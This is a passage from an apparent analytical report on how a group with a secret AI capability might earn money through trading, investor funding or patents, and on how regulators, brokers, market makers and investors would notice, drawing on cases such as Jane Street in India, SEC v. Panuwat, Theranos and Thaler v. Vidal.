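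Many of the fund's investors were closer to the second case. The fund had returned more than 1,000% by the end of May, including 270% in 2026, and the half-year figure implies a further gain of about 46% in June. The original $225 million would then have grown to roughly $3.6 billion, so most of the fund's assets must have come from people who invested later. Investors as a group may have lost money even though the fund was up for the year. The September figure also excludes a further fall in AI shares in October.

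Aschenbrenner told investors in July that he had removed all leverage. The fund's returns show that a small team can make a great deal of money from AI progress without a secret capability. How much of that came from skill is unclear, because AI shares rose sharply over the same period and nobody outside the fund has published a regression that separates its alpha from its exposure to those shares.

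Jane Street, one of the fund's investors, lost $15 billion in July, its first losing month since 2016. Reports differ on how much of this came from the fund. Sen (2026), in *Exclusive-Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, attributed the whole loss to it, while a Bloomberg story in Fortune attributed part of the loss to bad bets on Asian shares. According to eFinancialCareers' summary of the Journal's report, Jane Street's $2.5 billion investment had grown to $10 billion and then lost up to $7 billion. This account is the most plausible because it fits the fund's 67% loss. If it is right, Jane Street, which has some of the world's best traders, also lost around $8 billion on its own positions that month.

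### When such trading is illegal

American law allows people to trade on better information than others have. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a memo by Michael, Griswold and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, defines insider trading as buying or selling securities on the basis of material non-public information, in breach of a duty of trust and with intent to deceive. Information is material if it would matter to investors. For AI companies and their staff, the hardest question is usually whether a duty exists.

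If an Anthropic employee had shorted IBM's shares before the COBOL post, they would have breached their duty to their employer by using its confidential plans for private gain. Lawyers call this misappropriation. Similar rules cover commodities and derivatives, so they could apply to bitcoin and to the suspicious Polymarket bets on OpenAI's and Google's releases.

An employee may be liable for insider trading even if the secret was about one company and the shares belonged to another. The leading case is *SEC v. Panuwat*. Matthew Panuwat worked for the drug company Medivation and learned in August 2016 that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes, he bought options on Incyte, a similar company that had no part in the deal. Incyte's shares rose about 8% when the deal became public, and Panuwat made about $107,000. Medivation's trading policy barred employees from using its confidential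 information to trade in other listed companies. A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. The judge refused to overturn the verdict and ordered a penalty of about $321,000, three times the profit.

This theory is called shadow trading, and it is still uncertain how far it extends. Michael and colleagues note that the SEC may now be less interested in such novel cases. But an AI company's employees would often have a weaker defense than Panuwat did, because a new AI product can affect a named competitor much more directly than the sale of one drug company affects another.

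By contrast, a company that trades on its own discoveries owes no general duty to the shareholders of other companies. In 1963, the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur found a rich deposit of copper and zinc in Ontario and kept it secret while it bought the surrounding land. An appeals court accepted in 1968 that the company had a good business reason for the secrecy, but ruled against employees who had bought the company's shares while the find was secret. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) that a buyer has no duty to reveal something merely because the seller doesn't know it.

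By this reasoning, an AI lab could probably have shorted IBM before publishing its own COBOL post, but it would still have had to check its confidentiality obligations. IBM and Anthropic had announced a partnership in October 2025, and partnership agreements often restrict how each side may use what it learns from the other. A lab that exaggerated its model's abilities to push down a rival's shares would commit fraud. A lab that traded its own shares while hiding an important breakthrough would also break the law, because it owes a duty to its own shareholders.

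An executive who uses the company's secret model to trade for a personal account is much closer to the misappropriating employee than to the lab. The model and its findings belong to the company, so the executive would need the company's informed consent. A small group that built its own model and feeds it only public information is in the safest position. Analysts have long been allowed to combine many public facts into a conclusion that nobody else has reached, and using AI doesn't obviously change this. According to Michael and colleagues, no reported case has yet dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model.

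European Union law is stricter. It bans trading by anyone who has inside information and knows, or should know, that it is inside information, even if they break no duty by trading. Trading on forecasts based on public data is still allowed, but knowledge of a lab's unannounced product could count as inside information about a listed competitor if news of the product would clearly move that competitor's share price.

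## How large trading profits come to be noticed

Noticing a large trading profit, finding out who made it and working out how they did it can happen years apart. Renaissance Technologies is well known in finance for the extraordinary profits of its Medallion fund, but after more than three decades outsiders still can't reproduce the fund's methods. If a group traded on a secret AI capability, market makers might notice their losses within days without knowing who was causing them. The group's broker would know its name from the start but might never learn how it made its profits.

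### Who sees what, and when

The table mostly reflects American rules.

| Observer | What they see | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Market makers | Whether prices move against them after a trade | Seconds to days |
| Exchange | Every order, and the broker that sent it | Immediately |
| Prime broker | The customer's name, positions, borrowing and profit | The same day |
| Market regulators | Orders in shares and options across all brokers | The next day |
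| The public | Large holdings of American shares | Up to 45 days after a quarter ends |
| Tax authorities | A year's profit | Often a year or more later |
| Staff who leave | The method itself | From the day they leave |

A prime broker, the bank that lends to a fund and holds its positions, values those positions every day to check that they still cover the loan. It worries mainly about losses and welcomes customers who keep making money. But American brokers must also send the Treasury a confidential report, normally within 30 days, when they suspect a customer is breaking the law. A run of well-timed bets just before company announcements could easily prompt such a report.

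Regulators have the most complete view of trading. Brokers and exchanges must report every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and options to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Each record includes a customer code, so regulators can connect orders that one customer sent through several brokers. Since 2025, brokers have not had to include individuals' names, but a regulator can ask the broker for them.

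The database takes in hundreds of billions of records a day, so regulators need software to search it for suspicious patterns. One pattern the SEC looks for is a trader's improbable success across many different securities. This is meant to catch people who repeatedly trade on inside information, but a trader using a very good AI forecaster would fit the pattern equally well.

Anyone who trades $20 million of American shares in a day also has to register with the SEC as a large trader. The group with $10 million of its own money and $40 million of positions would probably reach that threshold on its first day. The SEC keeps these registrations confidential.

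The public learns much less, and later. A firm that holds over $100 million of listed American shares at the end of any month must publish its holdings, starting with a list for 31 December that is due in mid-February. These lists show holdings at the end of each quarter, so they reveal much more about a fund that holds shares for months, such as Situational Awareness, than about one that trades every day. Buying more than 5% of a single company triggers a faster filing.

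### How market makers react to a skilled trader

Market makers can reduce a group's trading advantage before anyone knows the group exists. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom explained how in a 1985 model of adverse selection.

Suppose a share will be worth either $100.20 or $99.80 tonight, with equal probability, and only the group knows which. Everyone else buys or sells at random. If one trade in 20 comes from the group, a market maker breaks even by selling at $100.01 and buying at $99.99. It makes 1 cent on average on each of the 19 ordinary trades and loses 19 cents on the group's trade.

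The group then grows until it makes 5 of every 20 trades. At the old prices, the market maker would earn 15 cents from the other traders and lose 95 cents to the group. To break even, it has to sell at $100.05 and buy at $99.95, so that it earns 75 cents from the other traders and loses 75 cents to the group. It can find these prices by trial and error, without knowing who is winning or why.

If the group makes a fraction μ of all trades, the break-even selling price is 100 + 0.20·μ, and the group earns 0.20·(1 − μ) per share. Its edge in the example falls from 19 cents to 15. In the impact formula, the maximum daily profit is proportional to the cube of the edge, so this fall would cut the maximum by about half.

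The market maker also raises its price after each purchase, because a purchase is a sign that the share may be worth more. When the group makes a quarter of the trades, the fifth purchase in a row costs $100.17, which leaves a profit of only 3 cents.

Real market makers check how prices move in the seconds and minutes after each trade. If they keep losing on orders from one broker, they can offer that broker worse prices or stop dealing with it. On an anonymous exchange, they have to widen their spreads for everyone. The Tokyo experiment with scrambled identities suggests that guessing who is behind an order explains little of the market impact in heavily traded shares. It probably matters more in small markets, where one group could easily make a quarter of the trades.

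### How long skill takes to show

A broker that wants to know whether a customer is skilled or lucky can calculate the t-statistic of the account's return above cash. With a Sharpe ratio S and a record of T years, it is typically:

t = S·√T

Luck alone produces a t-statistic of 3 or more in about one account in 740. An account with an annual Sharpe ratio of S takes (t/S)² years to reach a given t-statistic, t.

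| Sharpe ratio | Time to reach t = 3 | Time to reach t = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 years | 16 years |
| 2 | 2 years and 3 months | 4 years |
| 4.3 | About 6 months | About 10 months |
| 10 | About a month | About 2 months |

A group trading at the Kelly leverage needs an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.3 to turn $10 million into $1 billion in six months. The t-statistic of its returns reaches about 3 over that period, so its skill becomes clear to the broker at about the time it has made the money. The same is true of faster and slower traders, because an account's logarithmic growth at this leverage is S²·T/2, where S is the annual Sharpe ratio and T is the time in years. This equals t²/2, where t is the t-statistic. When t reaches 3, the account has typically grown by a factor of e^4.5, or about 90, whether that took a month or nine years.

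The broker would certainly notice $10 million becoming $100 million, but it couldn't rule out luck. If the trader borrows as much as the Kelly formula recommends, a tenfold gain corresponds to a t-statistic of only 2.1, which about one unskilled account in 60 would reach by chance. If the trader borrows much less, as Medallion does, the broker could tell skill from luck long before a hundredfold gain.

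Even a t-statistic of 3 isn't conclusive for a broker that compares many accounts, because one or two in every 1,000 customers with no skill will reach it by chance. The broker may therefore want to wait for a t-statistic of 4. Before calculating it, the broker has to remove beta, the part of the return that comes from movements in the whole market, because almost any account that borrows to buy shares looks skilful when the market is rising.

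### Jane Street in India

Jane Street exposed one of its most profitable trading strategies by suing to protect it. In April 2024, it sued the hedge fund firm Millennium and two of its own former traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, who had gone to work there. Jane Street blacked out much of its complaint to keep the strategy secret. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that inadvertent disclosures at a hearing a week later revealed that the strategy involved options in India and had made $1 billion in 2023.

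The two sides disagreed about how much the traders' departure had cost Jane Street. Jane Street said that its profits from the strategy had halved in March and that it had lost more than $150 million. Schadewald replied that the pair had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April, according to BNN Bloomberg. Millennium later pointed to record profits at Jane Street's Indian options team after the two had left. The firms settled that December on undisclosed terms, according to Claims Journal (2024). It is therefore unclear how much of Jane Street's trading advantage the traders took with them.

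Press reports about the lawsuit had a bigger effect, leading India's market regulator, SEBI, to begin examining Jane Street's trades the same month, according to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). The investigation found that the firm had made 365 billion rupees in India between January 2023 and March 2025, which Fortune (2025) put at about $4.3 billion. The exchange had records of the trades all along, but the firm had been making these profits for at least 15 months before the hearing drew SEBI's attention to them.

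SEBI might have noticed Jane Street's trading without the lawsuit. In December 2024, it saw that a few traders were taking by far the largest risks on the days options expired, and it set up a team to investigate. The exchange warned Jane Street in February 2025. On 3 July, nearly 15 months after the hearing, SEBI barred the firm from the Indian market and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees (then about $570 million) in allegedly unlawful gains, or about 13% of the profits.

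The accounts were easy to find because Jane Street had opened them with its own email domain. SEBI chose which trades to study by ranking the days by profit on options tied to Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. It stressed that profits could serve as an alert but were not in themselves a sign of illegality.

On the best day, 17 January 2024, Jane Street made 7.35 billion rupees, or about $88 million. SEBI alleges that the firm bought bank shares and futures in the morning, which supported the index, while making a bet 7.3 times as large that the index would fall. During the buying, Jane Street made between 15% and 25% of all purchases in nearly all of the shares. It then sold the shares and futures.

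Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer told the appeal tribunal that shares in the index had risen while the firm was selling them (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also says the exchange's own surveillance reports found no manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

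The case is still open. SEBI lifted the ban in July 2025 after Jane Street put the money in escrow, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by early October 2026. Business Standard's *Jane Street to SAT* (2026) reports that the firm wants SEBI to release the order records with the counterparties' details, and the complaint from a hedge fund manager in the United Arab Emirates. The tribunal finished hearing oral arguments on that request on 8 October. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal received written arguments from both sides on 21 October and reserved its decision.

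The tax office took longer than SEBI to act. In late March 2026, it challenged the tax treatment of around 80 billion rupees of Jane Street's income from the year to March 2024, according to Outlook Business' *Income Tax Dept Challenges Jane Street's Singapore Treaty Benefits*. The firm had booked most of its Indian trading profits in Singapore, whose tax treaty with India exempts them. The dispute is over whether avoiding tax was one of the main reasons for booking them there.

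SEBI could reconstruct Jane Street's trades minute by minute without needing to know how the firm's software forecasts prices. A regulator could investigate a group with a secret model in the same way, without examining the model.

### Bets on Google and OpenAI

Prediction markets can expose a winner much faster. Each December, Google publishes a list of the year's most popular searches, and Polymarket lets people bet on who will be on it. In late 2025, an account called AlphaRaccoon made over $1.2 million from these bets. Edelstein (2026) recalled in *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* that by December people were publicly asking whether the account's owner worked at Google.

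Prosecutors named the account's owner in May 2026, less than six months after Google published the list. They charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* that the FBI had traced the account's cryptocurrency payments and that Polymarket had helped. Prosecutors say Spagnuolo had access to Google's search data and changed the bets as the data changed. In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges.

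The account's accuracy was suspicious in itself. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, says Spagnuolo bet on at least 23 contracts with near-perfect accuracy, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Sues Google Employee Over Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket*. The chance of winning 23 independent bets at even odds is one in 8.4 million, though the real odds were less extreme because the contracts overlapped and a bet that an unlikely person won't make the list is easy to win.

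OpenAI dismissed an employee after an internal investigation found that they had used confidential information on prediction markets. It has not named the employee, and the trades and the sum involved are not public. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report in WIRED, also describes an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales. The company examined bets on OpenAI events since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious. It considered each account's age, trading history and amount staked.

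In the clearest cluster, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. Another new account won over $16,000 by betting that Altman would return as chief executive after the board removed him in 2023, and never bet again.

These patterns are suspicious but don't prove that OpenAI staff owned the accounts. They would be stronger evidence if Unusual Whales had also counted the new accounts that made similar bets and lost. Polymarket's ledger is public, so anyone can notice a suspicious profit. But the ledger shows account codes instead of names, so it usually takes a platform, an employer or an investigator to connect the profit to a person.

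### Madoff's ignored returns

Bernard Madoff's fund shows that people can notice implausible returns for years and do nothing. Harry Markopolos, an analyst whose employer wanted a product to compete with Madoff's, worked out that the returns could not be real and took the evidence to the SEC in May 2000. Madoff had reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500 had fallen in 28 of them. Markopolos also argued that Madoff's supposed strategy would have needed more options than existed.

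Markopolos sent the SEC further warnings, including a long one in 2005. The fraud ended only in December 2008, when investors asked for their money back and Madoff could not pay. Customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had never checked with an independent party whether Madoff was really trading.

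Madoff's reported profits were fictitious, but some suspicious investors thought he was making real ones by trading ahead of customers' orders at his large market-making business.

A group with real profits might attract attention sooner than Madoff did, because a successful trader in a small market leaves many losing counterparties who could complain. Madoff's trades were fictitious, so they had no counterparties. Regulators can now also check reported trades in American shares and options against the Consolidated Audit Trail.

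### From a profitable account to an AI capability

An investigator who found a group's unusual profits would probably suspect a crime before suspecting a better AI. Inside information is the obvious explanation when a trader keeps buying before good news. Ordinary tips would be a less likely explanation if the trades covered hundreds of companies, because few traders have contacts at that many.

The next suspicion might be hacking. In 2015, the SEC charged 32 people and firms over a scheme in which hackers stole press releases from newswire services and traders used them before publication. It made more than $100 million by trading in many unrelated companies. A group with a strong AI would find this suspicion hard to dispel, because a model that can forecast earnings may also be able to break into computers.

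If the trading account belonged to an AI lab or one of its executives, investigators would immediately suspect an unreleased model. The same profits at a small firm of former traders would look like those of any successful trading firm. Even admitting that it used AI would reveal little about the firm, since Bridgewater and many others say they use it too.

A regulator can also ask a firm to explain its trades. Jane Street gave SEBI a written explanation ten days after their meeting in August 2024. The SEC can demand documents and sworn testimony, and lying to it is a crime. It usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it could learn of a secret model long before the public or rival labs did.

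An investigator could test whether the group had a better model by giving the best public models the information available at the time of each trade. If those models did no better than chance on trades that the group mostly won, a secret capability would become a serious possibility, but so would private data or a better trading system.

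## Raising money from investors without showing the technology

Investors can give a group far more money than it could earn in its first six months of trading or contract work, and they may do so before it has a product. Since 2024, several AI companies founded by famous researchers have raised hundreds of millions or billions of dollars this way. None is known to have had a secret capability when it raised the money. Investors were mostly paying for the founders' reputations, so unknown people with a much better model might raise less unless they were willing to show it.

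### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Three months later it had ten employees and had raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. One of the investors was a partnership that Gross helped run. According to Business Day (2024), Gross said the company wanted investors who would accept a couple of years of research before any product. Sutskever said only that he had found a different "mountain" to climb and would approach scaling differently from OpenAI.

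In spring 2025, when SSI had about 20 employees, it raised another $2 billion. Israel Hayom (2025), relaying a Wall Street Journal story, put its valuation at $30 billion, while Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* put it at $32 billion. Both figures could be right if the lower one excludes the new money.

Nvidia then invested $5 billion in July 2026, in a deal that came together within weeks, according to Seetharaman's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* (2026). SSI still had no product or revenue. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives the company's total funding as $7 billion, but the three rounds add up to $8 billion, the figure in FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). By mid-November SSI had about 50 staff and had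 not released a model, paper or demonstration.

SSI guards its research closely. It discourages employees from naming it on LinkedIn, and job candidates have to leave their phones in a box that blocks signals. But Nvidia, its biggest investor, invested after getting "rare access" to the research, according to the companies' joint announcement (SSI and Nvidia, 2026). So SSI raised its largest sum by showing its work to one company. How much the earlier investors saw is not public.

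### Thinking Machines Lab and newer companies

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 30 people. By June it had raised nearly $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, not counting the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). It raised the money without revealing what it was building and asked each investor for at least $50 million, McKay wrote in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*. Such a high minimum limits how many people hear the pitch.

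The next round has been much harder. In October 2025 the company released Tinker, a tool for customising open models, and soon afterwards it was seeking up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. It evidently didn't get that price, because in September 2026, two months after releasing its first model, it was in talks at a valuation of about $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put the sum at $5 to $6 billion. Nvidia had already invested an undisclosed amount that March. The company was still preparing the round in November, by which time a third of its team had left, according to Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится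 привлечь $5 млрд*.

Three newer companies have also raised large first rounds before selling anything. Periodic Labs, founded by Liam Fedus from OpenAI and Ekin Dogus Cubuk from Google DeepMind, told investors it would build AI scientists that run experiments in automated laboratories. Humans&, whose founders came from Anthropic, xAI, Google and Stanford, proposed AI that helps people work together. Both companies had around 20 staff. AMI Labs, founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, is working on models that learn how the physical world behaves, an approach he described in a public paper in 2022.

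| Company | Date of round | Months since founding | Raised | Valuation including new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | September 2024 | 3 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| SSI | April 2025 | 10 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| Thinking Machines | June 2025 | 4 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Periodic Labs | September 2025 | About 6 | $300 million | Not announced |
| Humans& | January 2026 | About 4 | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
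| AMI Labs | March 2026 | About 4 | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| SSI | July 2026 | 25 | $5 billion | Not announced |

The table lists only successes and leaves out well-known researchers who asked for a billion dollars and were turned down, so it shows how much researchers can raise on reputation, not how much they usually raise.

### Why investors accept so little information

The founders' past work is public even when their current work is not. Sutskever co-wrote AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the current boom in neural networks, and later worked on the GPT models. Reuters attributed SSI's rapid rise to his record of predicting what would work next. Investors in the hedge fund Situational Awareness similarly backed a founder who had published an argument but had never run a fund.

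The possible payoff is also enormous. Suppose SSI will end up worth either nothing or $1 trillion, which is roughly what its largest rivals are worth now. An investor who buys in at a $32 billion valuation breaks even on average if the chance of success is 3.2%, or 6.4% if later rounds halve the investor's share. Nobody can say with much confidence that Sutskever's chance is below 6%, and an investor who missed OpenAI and Anthropic may not want to miss another company like them.

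Much of the money comes from a few companies that have their own reasons to invest. Nvidia put $189 billion into AI in 2026, according to *Life after Jensen* (Garfinkle, 2026). It sells chips to the companies it backs, and Globes expects SSI to spend Nvidia's $5 billion on them. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so $5 billion of chips costs it only around $1.25 billion to make, though it gives up more than that if it could have sold the same chips to someone else. Relying on one backer is also risky for the start-ups. *Life after Jensen* reported that they were bracing for a slowdown when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November. Nvidia at first rejected Huang's return but reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

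Contracts also limit the investors' losses. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founders and staff receive anything from a sale of the company. An investor who paid $2 billion for 6.25% of SSI would get only $625 million from a $10 billion sale if shareholders split the proceeds by ownership, but a standard preference would pay back the full $2 billion. The preference doesn't help if the company spends all its money and nobody wants to buy it. But big technology companies often want the staff, and Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025.

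### What investors get, and how the secret gets out

American venture deals tend to start from model contracts published by the National Venture Capital Association, an industry group. Founders in demand can negotiate away some of the rights these contracts give investors.

| Usual right | Effect on secrecy and control |
|---|---|
| Information rights | Large investors receive quarterly and annual accounts and a budget, and may visit, but the company can usually withhold trade secrets |
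| Board seat | A director can normally inspect company records, including technical ones |
| Staged payment | The company must show that it has reached a milestone before it gets the next instalment |
| Vetoes | Investors must approve a sale of the company and, often, the licensing of important technology |

Even in ordinary accounts, the computing bill suggests how large a model the company is training. A group that secretly traded with its model would also have to record the profits, and any careful investor would ask where revenue came from if the known products couldn't explain it.

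A famous founder can negotiate control of the board when raising money. Investors in Thinking Machines reportedly agreed that Murati's board vote would outweigh those of all the other directors combined. A founder with that much control could refuse to give the investors on the board a demonstration, though directors would still have a legal right to information.

Investors can also draw attention to a company's secret work by talking about it publicly. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would launch a model that month. No launch followed, but the remark led to weeks of speculation about what SSI had built. Other investors were reportedly pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

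Some investors are close to competitors, or are competitors themselves. Alphabet owns a stake in SSI, sells it computing power and builds its own models. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every rival. Confidentiality agreements can forbid an investor from passing on what it learns, but its managers will still know that an approach works when they decide what to fund next. People who leave a company also take knowledge with them, and Gross left SSI for Meta a year after co-founding it.

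A group with a six-month lead might send its investors only one or two sets of quarterly accounts before rivals caught up, and it might never need a second round. It would therefore probably reveal the most during the pitch. Venture firms often refuse to sign confidentiality agreements before a first meeting because they see many similar companies. If the group showed its technology without an agreement, it could even lose legal protection, since American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

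### What the law lets a company hide

A private American company can sell shares to wealthy or professional investors without giving them a standard set of disclosures. It usually files a short public notice, called Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The form lists the company's executives and directors and the amount it is raising, but doesn't describe how its technology works.

The company still cannot legally mislead investors. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, covers private and public sales. It bans false statements about material facts, and it bans half-truths, statements that mislead because of what they leave out. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that silence alone does not violate this part of the rule.

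It is generally legal for a lab to tell investors nothing about its model's test scores. But if it says that the model scored 97% on a hard test and leaves out that the model had trained on the answers, it has told a half-truth, even if the score is real. Opinions are legally safer, but they can also mislead. SSI's statement that its research is worth scaling up would be misleading if Sutskever didn't believe it, or if SSI had left out facts that made the belief unreasonable.

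A group with a real secret capability would be tempted to understate it to investors. New investors would have little reason to complain, because they would pay less for their shares than the shares were worth. But founders who hid a breakthrough while buying back an early investor's shares at a low price would be breaking the law.

Selling shares to the public requires much more disclosure. The company has to publish audited accounts, describe its business and its risks, and explain how it will use the money. Investors can sue if it leaves out a fact the rules require, even if it didn't mean to deceive them. It can usually black out trade secrets in the contracts it files, and it doesn't have to publish a model's design. Anthropic's offering in November 2026 was worth $81.3 billion, according to the headline of Dominguez and Tottman's *Anthropic's $81.3B IPO* (2026). That is ten times what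 SSI has raised in total, but rivals could also learn from the filing what Anthropic earns and how much computing power it has agreed to buy.

### Theranos

Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. It raised more than $700 million and reached a valuation of about $9 billion while keeping its technology secret even from many of its investors.

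The crime at Theranos was deceiving investors, not keeping the technology secret. The SEC's 2018 complaint alleged that Theranos's own machine could perform only a small number of tests and that the company ran most of them on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. Theranos had told investors that it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, but it took in a little over $100,000. Holmes had also sent investors favourable reports that carried drug companies' logos but were not written by those companies.

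At her trial, Holmes testified that Theranos had kept quiet about modifying other companies' machines because the modifications were a trade secret. That could justify refusing to explain how they worked, but not letting investors believe that Theranos's own machine was doing the tests. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors, and a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

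The fraud lasted for years partly because Theranos could use secrecy as an excuse whenever someone asked for proof. The Wall Street Journal exposed the problems in October 2015, with the help of former employees. An AI company can more easily let an investor test its technology. The investor could bring a hundred new problems that public models fail to solve and watch the secret model solve them, without seeing its code or learning how the company trained it. But the investor would then know that the capability exists, which may be the part of the secret most valuable to a rival.

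### Who controls the money

Raising money from investors brings in more early on than any other route. SSI had $1 billion after three months. A trader starting with $10 million would need a Sharpe ratio of about 4.3 to reach that sum in six months, and a software company that grew as fast as Lovable would bill perhaps $19 million in that time.

The money belongs to the company, however, and its directors have to spend it in the interests of the company and its shareholders, for example on computing power and researchers. If a few executives used it to fund their own political campaign or a private trading account, they would be misusing company property, and investors could sue them or go to the police. Some of the money may also be committed from the start, because a chip maker can tie its investment to an order for its chips.

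A founder can get money to spend freely by selling some of their own shares. Someone who owned 20% of a company worth $32 billion could sell a twentieth of that stake for $320 million. Existing investors usually have the right to buy such shares first or to sell some of their own alongside, so they would hear about the sale beforehand and want to know the reason for it.

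## Patents and licences on inventions made with AI

A group that doesn't want to sell shares to investors can sell or license its inventions one at a time. If its model designs a drug or a battery material, the group can patent the result without describing the model. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so the group can keep earning from it long after rivals have caught up. But the money usually comes slowly, and a group whose AI does most of the inventing may struggle to get American patents, because American law allows them only on inventions that a person conceived.

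### From discovery to the first payment

Suppose the model proposes a new coating for battery electrodes. The group will probably have to make and test the coating before applying for a patent, because the application must describe it well enough for other specialists to make and use it. The group can't claim every coating that the model predicts will work. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), Amgen had identified only 26 antibodies in a class that might have had millions, and the Supreme Court rejected its claims to the whole class.

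The group then files its application with the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). An examiner compares the coating with earlier inventions and often rejects some claims at first, which the group can then defend or narrow. The office was allowing about 75% of applications in early 2026 (Crouch, 2026, *The Real-Time View*).

| Step | Average time since filing | Money the group could get |
|---|---|---|
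| Filing | None | Price of the pending application, or an upfront licence fee |
| Publication | About 18 months | A right to royalties from this date, if the office later grants the patent |
| Examiner's first response | About 22 months | Nothing new |
| Final decision | About 29 months | Licence fees backed by the threat of a lawsuit |
| First sales of a product | Often years | A percentage of the sales |

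Squires (2026), in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, told Congress that in February 2026 applicants waited an average of 22.2 months for a first response and 27.9 months for a final decision. The wait for a final decision had been 26.2 months in January 2025. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026) that this wait had risen by 11% since January 2025, which would make it about 29 months. The office's traditional measure excludes applications whose owners ask for another round of examination (USPTO, *Patents data at a glance*), so difficult cases take longer.

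Applicants can pay about $4,500 for priority treatment, and the patent office then aims to decide within 12 months. Applicants whose claims a foreign office has already allowed can instead use the Patent Prosecution Highway, which cuts the average wait for a first response to about 11 months, according to Miller Johnson's *Slowdown on Patent Prosecution Highway (PPH), But Still Twice As Fast* (2026). Neither route would usually produce a patent within a six-month lead.

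The group can still get paid before the patent is granted, by selling or licensing the application as soon as it has filed. A buyer will pay less at this stage because the patent office may refuse the application. The buyer will also want to test the coating first, which can take months. Stanford University licensed PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine, to Google in 1998, three years before the patent was granted. Stanford took part of its payment in shares and eventually sold them for $336 million, but only after Google listed on the stock market in 2004.

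Royalties take longer still, because a manufacturer may need years to test the coating and adapt its factory before it can sell batteries that use it. If it then sells $200 million of these batteries a year and pays a 3% royalty, the group receives $6 million annually.

### Who can be the inventor

The leading American case is the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, applied for two patents and named his system DABUS as the only inventor. He said he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention. The court ruled that an inventor must be human, because the Patent Act calls inventors "individuals". It did not decide whether a person can patent something invented with an AI's help.

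Courts and patent offices in most other countries have reached the same conclusion. Mondaq's *AI Inventor Coming to Canada* lists refusals in Australia, China, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. South Africa accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether inventions are new. If a foreign filing names only an AI as inventor, the USPTO won't let an applicant base an American filing on it.

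In February 2024 the USPTO issued guidance on inventions that people make with AI. The guidance relied on the Pannu factors, a test that courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors (Masanka 2026, *The Human Element*). Under that test, a person's contribution has to be significant compared with the whole invention.

The USPTO withdrew its earlier guidance in November 2025. Its replacement, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, so a person working alone with AI has no joint inventor. To qualify as the inventor, that person must have formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both sets of guidance rest on the same court decisions, and that the new one mainly encourages examiners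 to grant patents more readily.

It is unclear how this test applies to a very capable model. Suppose a chemist asks for a coating that lets a battery survive 5,000 charges, and the model replies with a formula. The chemist started with only a goal and now has a complete idea of the coating, but that idea came from the model. The USPTO accepts that a tool may generate ideas, yet it still requires a human to have conceived the invention. The chemist's claim would be stronger if they had chosen the ingredients or changed the formula after a failed test. A better model may therefore leave its owner with weaker patents, because people have less to contribute.

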